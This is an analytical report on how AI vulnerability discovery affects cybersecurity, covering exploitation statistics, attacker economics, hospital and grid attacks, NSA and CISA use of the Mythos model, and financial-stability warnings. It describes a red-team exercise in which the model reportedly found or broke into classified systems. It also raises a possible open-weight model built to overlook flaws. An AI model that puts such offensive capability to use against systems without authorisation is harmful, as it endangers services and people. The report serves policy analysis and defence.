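The paper's most encouraging result is a relative fall in the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication. That share was 1.4% before the launch, and it then fell relative to Chinese firms by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds.

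Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, or 1.4%. If the firms then publish 2,500 flaws and attackers again exploit 14, the share falls to 0.56%, even though nobody has prevented an attack. That drop of 0.84 points is close to the one Mosk found.

Mosk reaches the same conclusion and attributes the lower share of exploited flaws to growth in the total number published. The Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. That number did not change detectably relative to the large firms outside China.

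The unchanged number is still useful as evidence about C_pub. Publishing many more flaws could have given attackers many more ways in, but there is no sign that it did. A standard scoring system that predicts attacks rated the extra flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. The number of flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but attacks did not increase.

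Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws available. If so, the result may not last. CISA has already observed that AI lets attackers try more targets at once, so they could start to use exploits they have so far ignored.

The data on zero-days, which are flaws that attackers were already using at the time of publication, are similar. Their share of published flaws fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. But many zero-days become public because somebody detects an attack, while flaws found by scanning usually don't, so adding thousands of scanned flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days should have fallen too, but it did not.

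That does not rule out a benefit. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect quickly. Before the launch, attackers had also already prepared most of the exploits they used between April and September. If early discovery is working, the number of zero-days should fall later.

The counts are too small to support firm conclusions. For flaws exploited within three months, Mosk's margin of error runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The one-month count is less precise, and its margin of error includes a doubling.

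### How far the study can be trusted

Anthropic chose some of the largest and best-staffed software makers in the world, and they may have been about to increase their security work anyway. Two checks by Mosk make this explanation less likely. He found no significant difference in trend before the firms had access, and no effect when he treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier. But a small manufacturer would probably have benefited less from the same model.

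China's disclosure rules could also have distorted the comparison. Since 2021, China has required makers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and has barred anyone from publishing details before a fix is available. Tighter enforcement of these rules in April 2026 would have reduced Chinese disclosures and made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison, but the number of flaws that Chinese makers published themselves rose from about 46 a month to 62. The share published through organisations outside their control hardly changed. Officials could still have withheld flaws that never reached any public list.

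Chinese firms are a weaker comparison for attacks than for disclosures. Evidence of an attack on a flaw in a Chinese firm's product typically takes 175 days to appear, while for Glasswing firms it usually appears on or before the day the flaw is published. In the months Mosk compared, attackers exploited eight flaws in Chinese firms' products within three months of publication, compared with 59 in Glasswing firms' products. He calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established".

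The study also cannot show whether users installed the patches. A company may fix twice as many flaws while its customers fall further behind on installing the fixes. The resulting harm might appear only after several months, when attackers exploit the older flaws, so Mosk's longest window of three months could miss it.

Most importantly, the study covers a period when defenders had a better model than attackers. It is evidence that a head start helps defenders find flaws without immediate harm, but the fourth premise is mainly about what happens once attackers catch up.

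### The case for a dangerous transition

Carlini and colleagues favour the view that discovery at scale is dangerous in the short term but makes software safer in the long run. On this view, most of the danger comes from flaws that have built up over decades. Attackers and defenders can now both find these flaws easily, but defenders can remove them permanently and check new code before anyone uses it.

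Suppose a program has 1,000 old flaws. Each month defenders find and fix 10% of those that remain, while programmers add five new ones. After a year about 320 are left, after two years about 125, and the number eventually settles at 50. The first year is the most dangerous, because an attacker with a similar model still has hundreds of flaws to find.

The number of flaws remaining in the program settles at a level that depends on how many new ones developers add. If they scan their work before release and add only one flaw a month, it settles at 10. If they use AI to write much more code and add 50 a month, it settles at 500, and the program never becomes very safe. The argument therefore holds only if developers check new code at least as fast as they produce it.

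Pesoli and colleagues give reasons to think that even the transition might be less dangerous than it sounds. Turning a flaw that crashes a program into an attack that works reliably, on several versions and without being noticed, takes much more work. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for zero-day attacks on iPhones, and such prices reflect reliability and secrecy as well as the discovery of a flaw. Defenders can use cruder results, because an exploit that works once in a test is enough to persuade a maintainer that a flaw matters.

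Attackers also have ways in that don't require a software flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with misused passwords or other credentials, and 16% with phishing. A gang that can buy a stolen password has little reason to pay for a new exploit, however cheap flaws become.

Exploit prices could help test whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Prices tend to rise when software becomes harder to break into and fall when exploits are plentiful. If AI were helping attackers more, prices of exploits for well-defended products should drop. Public price lists cover only part of this market, but they would reflect exploits that attackers keep secret, which the CVE list omits.

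### The case that attackers keep the advantage

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI changes which targets are worth attacking. They consider a criminal who wants to take as much money as possible from many victims and is limited mainly by skilled labour. This criminal can tolerate a high failure rate if each attempt costs very little.

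Writing an exploit takes about the same work whether the software has 50 users or 50 million, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. Suppose 50 small clinics use the same old booking system, and an attacker could expect to make $1,000 from each. If an expert charges $100,000 to write the exploit, the clinics are safe because the attack would lose money, but if an AI agent can write it for $2,000, the attacker makes a profit of $48,000.

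AI could also increase what attackers earn from each victim. Ransomware gangs have often treated victims much the same way, because going through a company's files takes a long time. An AI agent could read the files, work out which matter most to the company, and adapt the ransom demand.

Zhuo and colleagues wrote in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview was announced. At the time, the best agents scored only 12.5% on one benchmark of attacks on real flaws. Their argument is mostly economic and does not require expert models, so later progress strengthens it. They conclude that defenders should build their own attacking agents, confine them to closed test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend.

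Failed attacks are somewhat riskier for the attacker than the argument implies. Each one gives someone a chance to notice the flaw, and once the software's maker learns of it, a patch can protect everyone who installs it. An attacker who tries the same zero-day on thousands of companies will probably not be able to use it for long. Detection and patching are a strong defence for a browser that updates itself and has a large security team.

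The clinics' booking system may have nobody watching for attacks and nobody left to write a patch. Defenders could find the same flaws by running the same model on it, but the clinics would be no safer if nobody could fix them. For this kind of software, attackers could keep the advantage long after the transition has ended for browsers and operating systems.

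## Public safety and national security

The fifth premise is that attacks on shared software spread harm to essential services, states and firms. It includes separate claims about public safety and national security. The first is that hospitals, water, power or transport will fail and people will be harmed as a result. The second is that a state will lose secrets, the use of its armed forces or its ability to act under threat. These harms can occur separately, as when a hospital's blood laboratory fails and endangers patients, or when a spy copies war plans without interrupting any service.

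Claims about service failures also need different evidence from claims about spying. When a service fails, people notice and can count the effects, such as cancelled operations. Spies try to leave as little trace as possible, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no spying has happened.

### From a flaw to a failed service

Suppose the software that lets a hospital's staff log in from home has a flaw. Patients come to harm only if all of these things happen:

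1. An attacker uses the flaw to get into the hospital's network.
2. The attacker moves from there to a system that care depends on, such as the one that reports blood tests.
3. The attacker disables that system or changes its data.
4. Staff cannot do the work another way in time.
5. A patient gets the wrong treatment, or gets the right one too late.

The second step fails if the hospital has segmented its network, dividing it into parts and guarding the connections between them. At a water company, segmentation can keep an intruder in the billing department away from the pumps. The third step depends on what the attacker wants. A gang may only steal records and threaten to publish them, and a spy usually wants everything to keep running. The fourth step fails if staff can fall back on paper forms, work the equipment by hand or send patients elsewhere.

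Suppose attackers get into 100 hospitals in a year, reach a vital system in 20 and disable it in 10, and staff manage without it in eight of those 10. In the other two hospitals, some patients don't get the care they need. If AI lets attackers get into 500 hospitals and the proportions stay the same, the number of hospitals where patients go without care rises from two to 10. It could rise further, because a hospital can send ambulances to its neighbour only if the neighbour is still working.

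### What past attacks did to services

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread between Windows computers around the world, locked their files and demanded payment. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other health services. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at more than 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further to reach an emergency department.

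*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) compared the week of the attack with ordinary weeks. It found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but found no difference in mortality. The attack was short, partly because a security researcher found a way that same day to stop WannaCry from spreading. A week of data would also miss patients whose illness got worse later because of a cancelled appointment.

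An attack in June 2024 did more lasting damage by disabling the systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures over the following months. A year later, one of them, King's College Hospital, said a long wait for a blood test result during the attack was among several factors that contributed to a patient's death. Segmentation inside the hospitals could not have prevented the disruption, because the systems that failed belonged to a supplier.

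Attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. They had broken into the networks of three electricity companies through deceptive emails, stolen passwords and used the companies' own remote controls to disconnect substations. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within a few hours. A company that had replaced its manual switches with fully automatic ones would probably have taken longer to restore power.

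These cases partly support the public safety claim. Attacks can interrupt care and power, and an attack on a shared supplier or widely used software can affect many places at once. But WannaCry used a flaw that already had a patch, and the attackers who cut power in Ukraine got in by deceiving employees. Neither attack needed a newly discovered flaw, so these cases are better evidence of the damage intruders can do than of how much AI discovery of flaws would add to it.

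Estimates of future harm are much less certain. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people, but it does not explain how it reached that number or define "affect". If a power company serves 100 million people, the number affected would be the same whether an attack turned off the lights for an hour or shut down hospitals for a week.

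### When a repair causes the outage

Repairing a flaw can also disrupt a service, even without an attack. On 17 November 2026, an internal network went offline at the US National Security Agency (NSA), where staff use it to store and share classified information. The outage followed work to patch PHP, the language behind most websites, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching.

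On 21 October, the FBI, the NSA and CISA told organisations to immediately patch the two critical PHP flaws that AI had helped to find, or to take affected systems offline until they could. The next day, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* that Cloudflare had seen millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. The number of attempts does not show how many succeeded.

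It is less certain that these two flaws led to the outage. Clayton referred to a PHP update from about ten days earlier, which may have been a later update. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) quotes a source who confirmed that PHP maintenance caused the outage, but reports that nobody had established whether AI or a person had found the vulnerability. The NSA spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance".

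The harm seems to have been limited. The agency closed its campus to most employees that evening and staggered their arrivals the next day, because logging in put the most strain on the network. Matishak's source said classified work continued. The network appeared to be fixed by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026).

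Hospitals that patch software in a hurry risk outages, and they have few spare systems to fall back on. As more flaws are discovered, hospitals will have more patches to install urgently. If one patch in 200 causes an outage, a hospital that installs 20 a year will have an outage every ten years on average, while one that installs 400 will have two a year. Testing each patch first reduces the number of outages but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

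The same month also showed how easily people can mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. US flights stopped nationwide a few days before the NSA outage, and banks, airlines and Microsoft had trouble too. CBS News reports that the flights stopped because maintenance on a telecommunications line overloaded old routers. *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*, also from CBS News, reports that Clayton and two other senior officials told Congress they had found no link between the failures and no sign of an attack. A rise in outages would therefore be poor evidence for the public safety claim unless investigators could separate attacks from botched updates and worn-out equipment.

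### From a flaw to a weaker state

To steal a state's secrets, an attacker has to get into a network that holds them, find the right files and copy them out without getting caught. Governments usually keep their most secret networks apart from the internet, so an outsider who knows of a flaw in a program on such a network may still need a bribed employee or an infected memory stick to reach it. Even someone who gets in may reach only part of the material, because many systems restrict users to the files they need for their work.

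To weaken a state's forces, an attacker has to disable something they need, such as communications or fuel supplies, for long enough to matter. This often fails because armed forces keep spare equipment and other ways to communicate. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists low-impact, reversible effects among the typical features of cyber conflict.

States may gain most by breaking into networks early and waiting to use their access. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that hackers working for China had entered American communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had kept their access to some for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. Such access could threaten both public safety and national security, since a government that fears blackouts at home may hesitate to act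 abroad, even if no service has failed.

Ordinary spying also continues. In October 2026, the NSA and its partners issued an advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government who were after sensitive data (NSA, 2026). An outage at the NSA, however, looked like a failed update to Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA. If China had been inside the agency's network, he said in Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*, it would have either destroyed the whole thing or stayed so quiet that nobody would ever know.

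### The test on classified US systems

Evidence for the national security claim includes a test in which US intelligence agencies ran Mythos on their own classified systems. On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him this.

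An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Warner's statement suggests that the head of the NSA thought the results serious enough to tell a senator about them. It is weak evidence for anything more precise, because Warner was repeating a conversation. "Broke into" could mean that the model took control of a system or that it found a way in without using it, and "almost all" could refer to every classified system or only to those in the test. Warner was also making a case for faster testing of AI models before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic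 Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

The official's account supports the narrower conclusion that the model quickly found real weaknesses in highly sensitive systems. It leaves open whether the model exploited them, because the official rejected only the inference that it had done so within hours. Officials also have reason to play down weaknesses in their own systems.

According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), a US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. This official may be the one who spoke to the Associated Press, so the two reports may not be independent. All the accounts describe the work as a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*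 that nobody has claimed an outsider broke in.

The public does not know whether the testers gave the model source code or a network account, how severe the flaws were, or how many of them human testers would have found in the same time. These details would change what the test means. Since the agencies ran the test themselves, the model probably did not have to reach an isolated network from the internet, which is often the hardest step for a foreign spy. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that AI can find flaws in closely guarded systems, but poor evidence that an enemy with the same model could steal data from them.

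### Why states want flaws

Governments exploit software flaws as well as suffer from them. Intelligence agencies use secret flaws to spy on other states, and armed forces may use them to disable an enemy's equipment. A flaw stays useful to an agency until the software's maker learns of it and the target installs a patch. Every government that exploits flaws therefore has a reason to leave some software unrepaired, including software that its own hospitals use. Some governments have rules for deciding which flaws their agencies must reveal.

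The WannaCry ransomware spread through an exploit that the NSA had reportedly developed and used for years. An anonymous group published the exploit in April 2017, and a month later WannaCry was locking computers in British hospitals. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

AI could enlarge or destroy an agency's stock of software flaws. The stock roughly equals the number of flaws the agency finds each year multiplied by the number of years each stays useful. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan cites RAND research that put the average useful life of a zero-day exploit at 6.9 years. At that average, an agency that finds 10 flaws a year would hold about 69.

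Suppose AI lets the agency find 100 flaws a year, while other people with similar models find and report many of the same ones. If each flaw lasts a year, the agency's stock grows to 100. If each lasts three months, the stock shrinks to 25. At about eight months, the stock stays the same, because the agency finds ten times as many flaws as before but each lasts a tenth as long.

*The end of the zero day as a nation state asset*, a blog post by the consultancy CND, argues that the value of keeping a flaw secret starts to collapse once flaws are cheap to find. That seems most likely for browsers and operating systems, where several companies are searching the same code and patches arrive quickly. Flaws in an old factory controller or a ministry's own software could last for years, because fewer people are looking and there may be nobody to write a patch. An agency with a better model than anyone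 else's could also keep finding flaws that others miss. Cheap discovery might therefore devalue smaller states' stocks of secret flaws more than those of the United States, at least while American agencies get the best models first.

### What the NSA and CISA do with Mythos

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 2026, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It was doing so even though the Department of Defense, which oversees it, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

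Some of the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model may be offensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that the agency uses the model in offensive operations and that Anthropic has placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt it. The Decoder adds that the model could be used to break into networks in China or Iran, and that it is unclear whether the engineers take part in active operations. Small Wars Journal describes the offensive use as unconfirmed.

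Three people familiar with the work told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that a CISA team was using Mythos to scan the government's own code for bugs that spies or criminals could exploit. Two of them said the team had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had searched or how serious the flaws were, so it is unclear from the report how much safer the government has become.

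The interests of CISA and the NSA can conflict. If CISA reports a flaw in a software library that both the American and Iranian governments use, the maintainer's patch protects American systems but may also end an NSA operation in Iran that relies on the flaw. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, the American systems stay exposed.

### Unequal protection and dependence on a few companies

In June 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, in more than 15 countries. Most of the world's nearly 200 countries therefore probably had no partner organisation, although many partners supply software or services abroad. For example, a ministry in Kenya receives the same Windows patches as one in Canada, but it must install them to be protected.

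The inequality is greater for software that only one country uses. Suppose a small country's hospitals run a records system from a local company. No large American firm has a reason to scan it, and the company may not have access to the best models. An attacker with an open-weight model can still search any copy he obtains. As large vendors fix their products, such systems may become more attractive targets.

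Wealthy allies have a different problem: someone else controls their access. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's two newest models. Government agencies, banks and large companies in allied countries lost access without warning, as did Britain's AISI, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. The allies kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said that "every nation will be asking what they need to achieve sovereignty."

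Defense One reports that even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 as a result of the same decision, though the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions.

Tuncdogan also warns that to search secret code with an American model, the British government may have to send that code to an American company, whose own security would then become a matter of British national security. He recommends a British-controlled platform that can switch between models, using the best commercial model for ordinary work and models that run on British machines for sensitive code.

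Using open-weight models would reduce a government's dependence on closed ones, but its most sensitive code would get a weaker search, because open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by several months on cyber tasks. One of the strongest candidates, GLM-5.3, comes from a Chinese company. A government could run it without sending any code abroad, but would have to make sure that the model was not designed to overlook certain flaws.

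The dependence is also less serious if other models are adequate substitutes. Finley reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the US government that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they are right, an ally that loses one supplier can switch to another, but the main alternatives also come from American companies, and the US government could restrict those too.

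### Stolen passwords and old flaws

Sceptics accept that attacks on hospitals and governments do harm, but doubt that newly found flaws will add much to that harm. In Verizon's 2025 figures, only a fifth of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and many of those flaws already had patches. Nearly twice as many breaches began with misused passwords or phishing.

The sceptics have good grounds for saying that typical break-ins don't depend on new flaws. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine didn't need one, and the frameworks that CISA warned about in November 2026 target known flaws.

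The figures are less informative about the worst cases, because they give a break-in at a dentist's office the same weight as one at a laboratory that serves several hospitals. They also record only how a breach began, so they can miss flaws used later. An intruder who enters with a stolen password, for example, may still need a flaw such as Copy Fail to take over the machine. The average matters even less for the national security claim, because a well-guarded agency may already have blocked the easier ways in, so its enemies have more use for a zero-day than a criminal does.

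The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) judges that AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term. The Academies advise the US government on science. The report argues that attackers can use AI to find targets and flaws faster, while defenders still have to coordinate people and install patches carefully. It also acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities.

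Official advice mostly avoids the dispute by recommending measures that work however an intruder gets in. *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, calls effective security controls the best defence and tells organisations to make sure they can detect and contain intruders. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's institutions, similarly recommends several layers of defence and early detection. Containment can keep a hospital's laboratory running after a break-in, and paper forms can help if it stops. A government has no comparable fallback if it detects a spy only after he has copied its files.

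## The wider economy

AI discovery of flaws could cost the economy money in four ways. Attackers could steal or extort more from individual firms. A flaw in shared software could stop many firms at once. Firms could spend more on emergency repairs and lose business when a repair goes wrong. The prices of flaws, and of checking and fixing them, could also change. Most available cost estimates date from before AI could find flaws at scale, so they show how expensive such failures can be but not how much AI has added to the cost.

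### Losses from attacks

Anthropic roughly estimates that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, but only part of that depends on software flaws. Verizon found that 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Pesoli and colleagues also cite a figure of 33% from Mandiant, a security firm that investigates break-ins, for cases where it could tell how the attacker got in. If losses followed the same proportions, exploited flaws would cost $100 billion to $165 billion a year, and a 10% rise in such attacks would add $10 billion to $17 billion. The real figures are probably lower, because much cybercrime is fraud that involves no break-in.

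Mosk's data show no sign of such a rise, but they cover only a few months and the products of only 13 firms with early access to Mythos Preview.

Each break-in could also become more expensive if attackers spread through a network before the victim can contain them. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike. In 2025, attackers took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they entered to others on the same network. A bank that needs an hour to react will often be too late to contain them. CrowdStrike sells tools for faster detection, and its average does not show how much of the speed comes from AI.

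Some of the losses fall on firms that the attackers never touched. In 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers. In a study that Mosk cites, Crosignani and colleagues examined NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in 2017. They found that the initial drop in profits grew about fourfold as it passed from the firms hit directly to their customers.

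### A thousand firms and one flaw

Suppose a thousand firms each face a 1% chance every year of losing £10 million to an attack. On average, ten firms are hit and the total loss is £100 million a year. If the attacks are independent, the total falls between £40 million and £160 million in about 96 years out of 100, and exceeds £200 million less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose all thousand firms run the same program, and there is a 1% chance each year that attackers exploit a flaw in it at every firm at once. The expected total loss is still £100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the firms lose nothing, and in the remaining year they lose £10 billion between them.

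Each firm has a 1% chance of losing £10 million in either case, so it has no reason of its own to pay more to avoid the second. Adrian and colleagues likewise argue that governments have to intervene because firms' incentives may not produce the level of security society needs.

Suppose an insurer charges each firm £120,000 a year, which brings in £120 million, and holds another £200 million in reserve. If the losses are independent, it can pay every claim in almost any year, but if one flaw hits all the firms, it owes £10 billion and can pay only about 3% of that. Saving £10 billion from premiums would take more than 80 years, and there is about a 10% chance that the flaw strikes in the first ten. Taking on more customers normally makes an insurer safer because losses average out, but new customers who run the same software only increase the most it could owe at once.

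Real risks lie between these cases, because a shared flaw will rarely hit every firm that has it. But even if only half of each firm's risk came from the shared flaw, the insurer would face the £10 billion bill on average once every 200 years.

Insurers protect themselves by capping payouts, buying cover from other insurers and excluding some events. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, put worldwide cyber premiums at about $15 billion in 2024, so a £10 billion loss would use up most of that year's premiums. Exclusions keep insurers solvent but leave the losses with their customers, who may then be unable to repay their banks.

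Simultaneous losses give bank supervisors a further reason to worry because they can stop banks from lending to each other. A bank whose payment system fails for a day can usually borrow from other banks. But if the same flaw stops payment systems at fifty banks on the same morning, many of them will be waiting for money that the others can't send, and healthy banks may hold on to their cash because they can't tell who will recover. Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026) quotes the IMF as saying that extreme losses "could trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets."

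Two past events indicate how much economic damage widespread software failures and attacks can do. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Press CrowdStrike on July Failure, AI Dangers During House Hearing*, the failure led to cancelled flights and surgeries, and Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million. Parametrix, a firm that measures such risks for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss. The White House put the worldwide damage from the NotPetya cyberattack at more than $10 billion.

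Failures of widely shared software have therefore cost roughly $5 billion to $10 billion each, but these losses are a poor guide to the worst case. In 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments network costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years, hundreds of times as much as either real event. It is much harder to estimate how likely such losses are, and whether AI has made them more or less likely.

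### Warnings from financial authorities

Within a week of the Mythos Preview announcement in April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model, according to Reuters reports cited by Mosk. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, spoke of the model cracking cyber risk open, and the Bank said it was testing the risks to the financial system. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said the international monetary system was unprepared, according to the OECD's *IMF Warns of AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risks to Global Financial System* (2026).

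Outsiders could check few of Anthropic's claims at the time, so these statements are better evidence of official concern than of the danger itself. Without relying on those claims, Spain's central bank, Banco de España, said in *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) that Mythos would be a further step in a steady improvement of attackers' tools even if it proved no better than its rivals, and that several such tools would probably spread.

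Authorities have since explained more precisely what worries them. Adrian and colleagues wrote in June that the main concern is scale, rather than new kinds of attack. Banks share cloud services, operating systems, open-source code and payment networks, and AI could help attackers find and exploit the same weakness at many of them at once. The note cites two ordinary technical failures, in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025, as evidence that operational problems can spread to core markets. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), which also treats common exposures separately from a general rise in attacks.

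Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers, he called cyber risk from the most advanced AI models the "most immediate concern" for global finance, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. He asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies." He also wanted authorities to support the safe release of models, and banks to make sure their most important suppliers could recover from an attack (FSB, 2026). In the same letter, he warned about high asset prices and heavy borrowing by investors, so a cyber shock might hit markets that were already fragile.

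The official advice is mostly about recovery. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) assumes that some attacks will get through and recommends controls that stop them from spreading. It also recommends cyber stress tests, in which supervisors check whether a bank could keep its critical services running through a simulated attack. *When machines attack* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, calls the new models a "game changer" for attackers but says they also offer defenders significant opportunities.

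These publications are not all independent of one another. Bailey spoke for both the Bank of England and the FSB. The IMF's Tobias Adrian was lead author on the June note and also wrote *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), which calls for central banks to cooperate more on cyber defence. The authorities' case is strongest on how damage would spread between banks, which earlier failures have partly shown, and weaker on how much AI has raised the chance of such an event.

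### The outages of 12–17 November 2026

In November 2026, outages hit several large American organisations within a week. Some people blamed attackers, and others blamed hurried patches for flaws that AI had found. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, counts seven outages in six days. HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* adds Marriott to the list, and Protos' *LIVE* (2026) adds the National Weather Service.

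| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook and related services, for about a day | A bug during a routine rerouting of traffic | Parekh |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flight departures nationwide, for more than four hours | A contractor's work in Arkansas set off an old router that flooded the network | Parekh |
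| 13–14 November | Workday | Payroll and timekeeping software | Not an attack | Parekh |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Transactions, which slowed down | A software bug in its own hardware | HeadTopics |
| 16 November | United Airlines | About 150 departures, which it held | Equipment tied to the FAA's old network | Parekh |
| 17 November | NSA | Classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance; Clayton blamed PHP patches | HeadTopics |
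| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and staff tools | An internal update | Parekh |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue | HeadTopics |
| 17 November | National Weather Service | Website, for about an hour | Routine network maintenance | Protos |

According to Mother Jones, the NSA's outage is the only one that reports have publicly linked to patching a flaw that AI helped find. The outage's link to that particular flaw is uncertain.

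Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the outages were connected. Senator Warner said they seemed to come from organisations rushing to patch, sometimes with several updates at once (Singh, *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*). Three unnamed sources told The Washington Sun that bank executives and NSA officials had privately given members of Congress the same explanation, according to The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said publicly that the failures were unrelated.

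The detailed accounts of the two most disruptive failures do not fit the theory that a rush to patch caused them. Microsoft's outage began with a fix that the company had released in July. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft rolled the fix out over several weeks under its normal safety procedure, and that it then ran for more than three months without trouble. The company's tests had missed a defect in the fix because they used older machines with fewer processor cores. On 12 November, extra traffic from Teams reached the affected servers while about 14% of capacity was offline. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the system passed the load of each failed server to the others, until more than 80% of those in North America had stopped responding. Microsoft did not immediately tell reporters what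 the July fix was for, so it may have been a security patch, but the company did not rush it out.

The FAA's failure came from a telecommunications upgrade. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was defective. The installation sent heavy traffic through a backup copper line, which disrupted 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

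JPMorgan's brief explanation is less conclusive, because the bank did not say what triggered the bug, and a bug can have no effect until somebody changes the system around it. The claim about private briefings could therefore be right about the banks even if it is wrong about Microsoft and the FAA.

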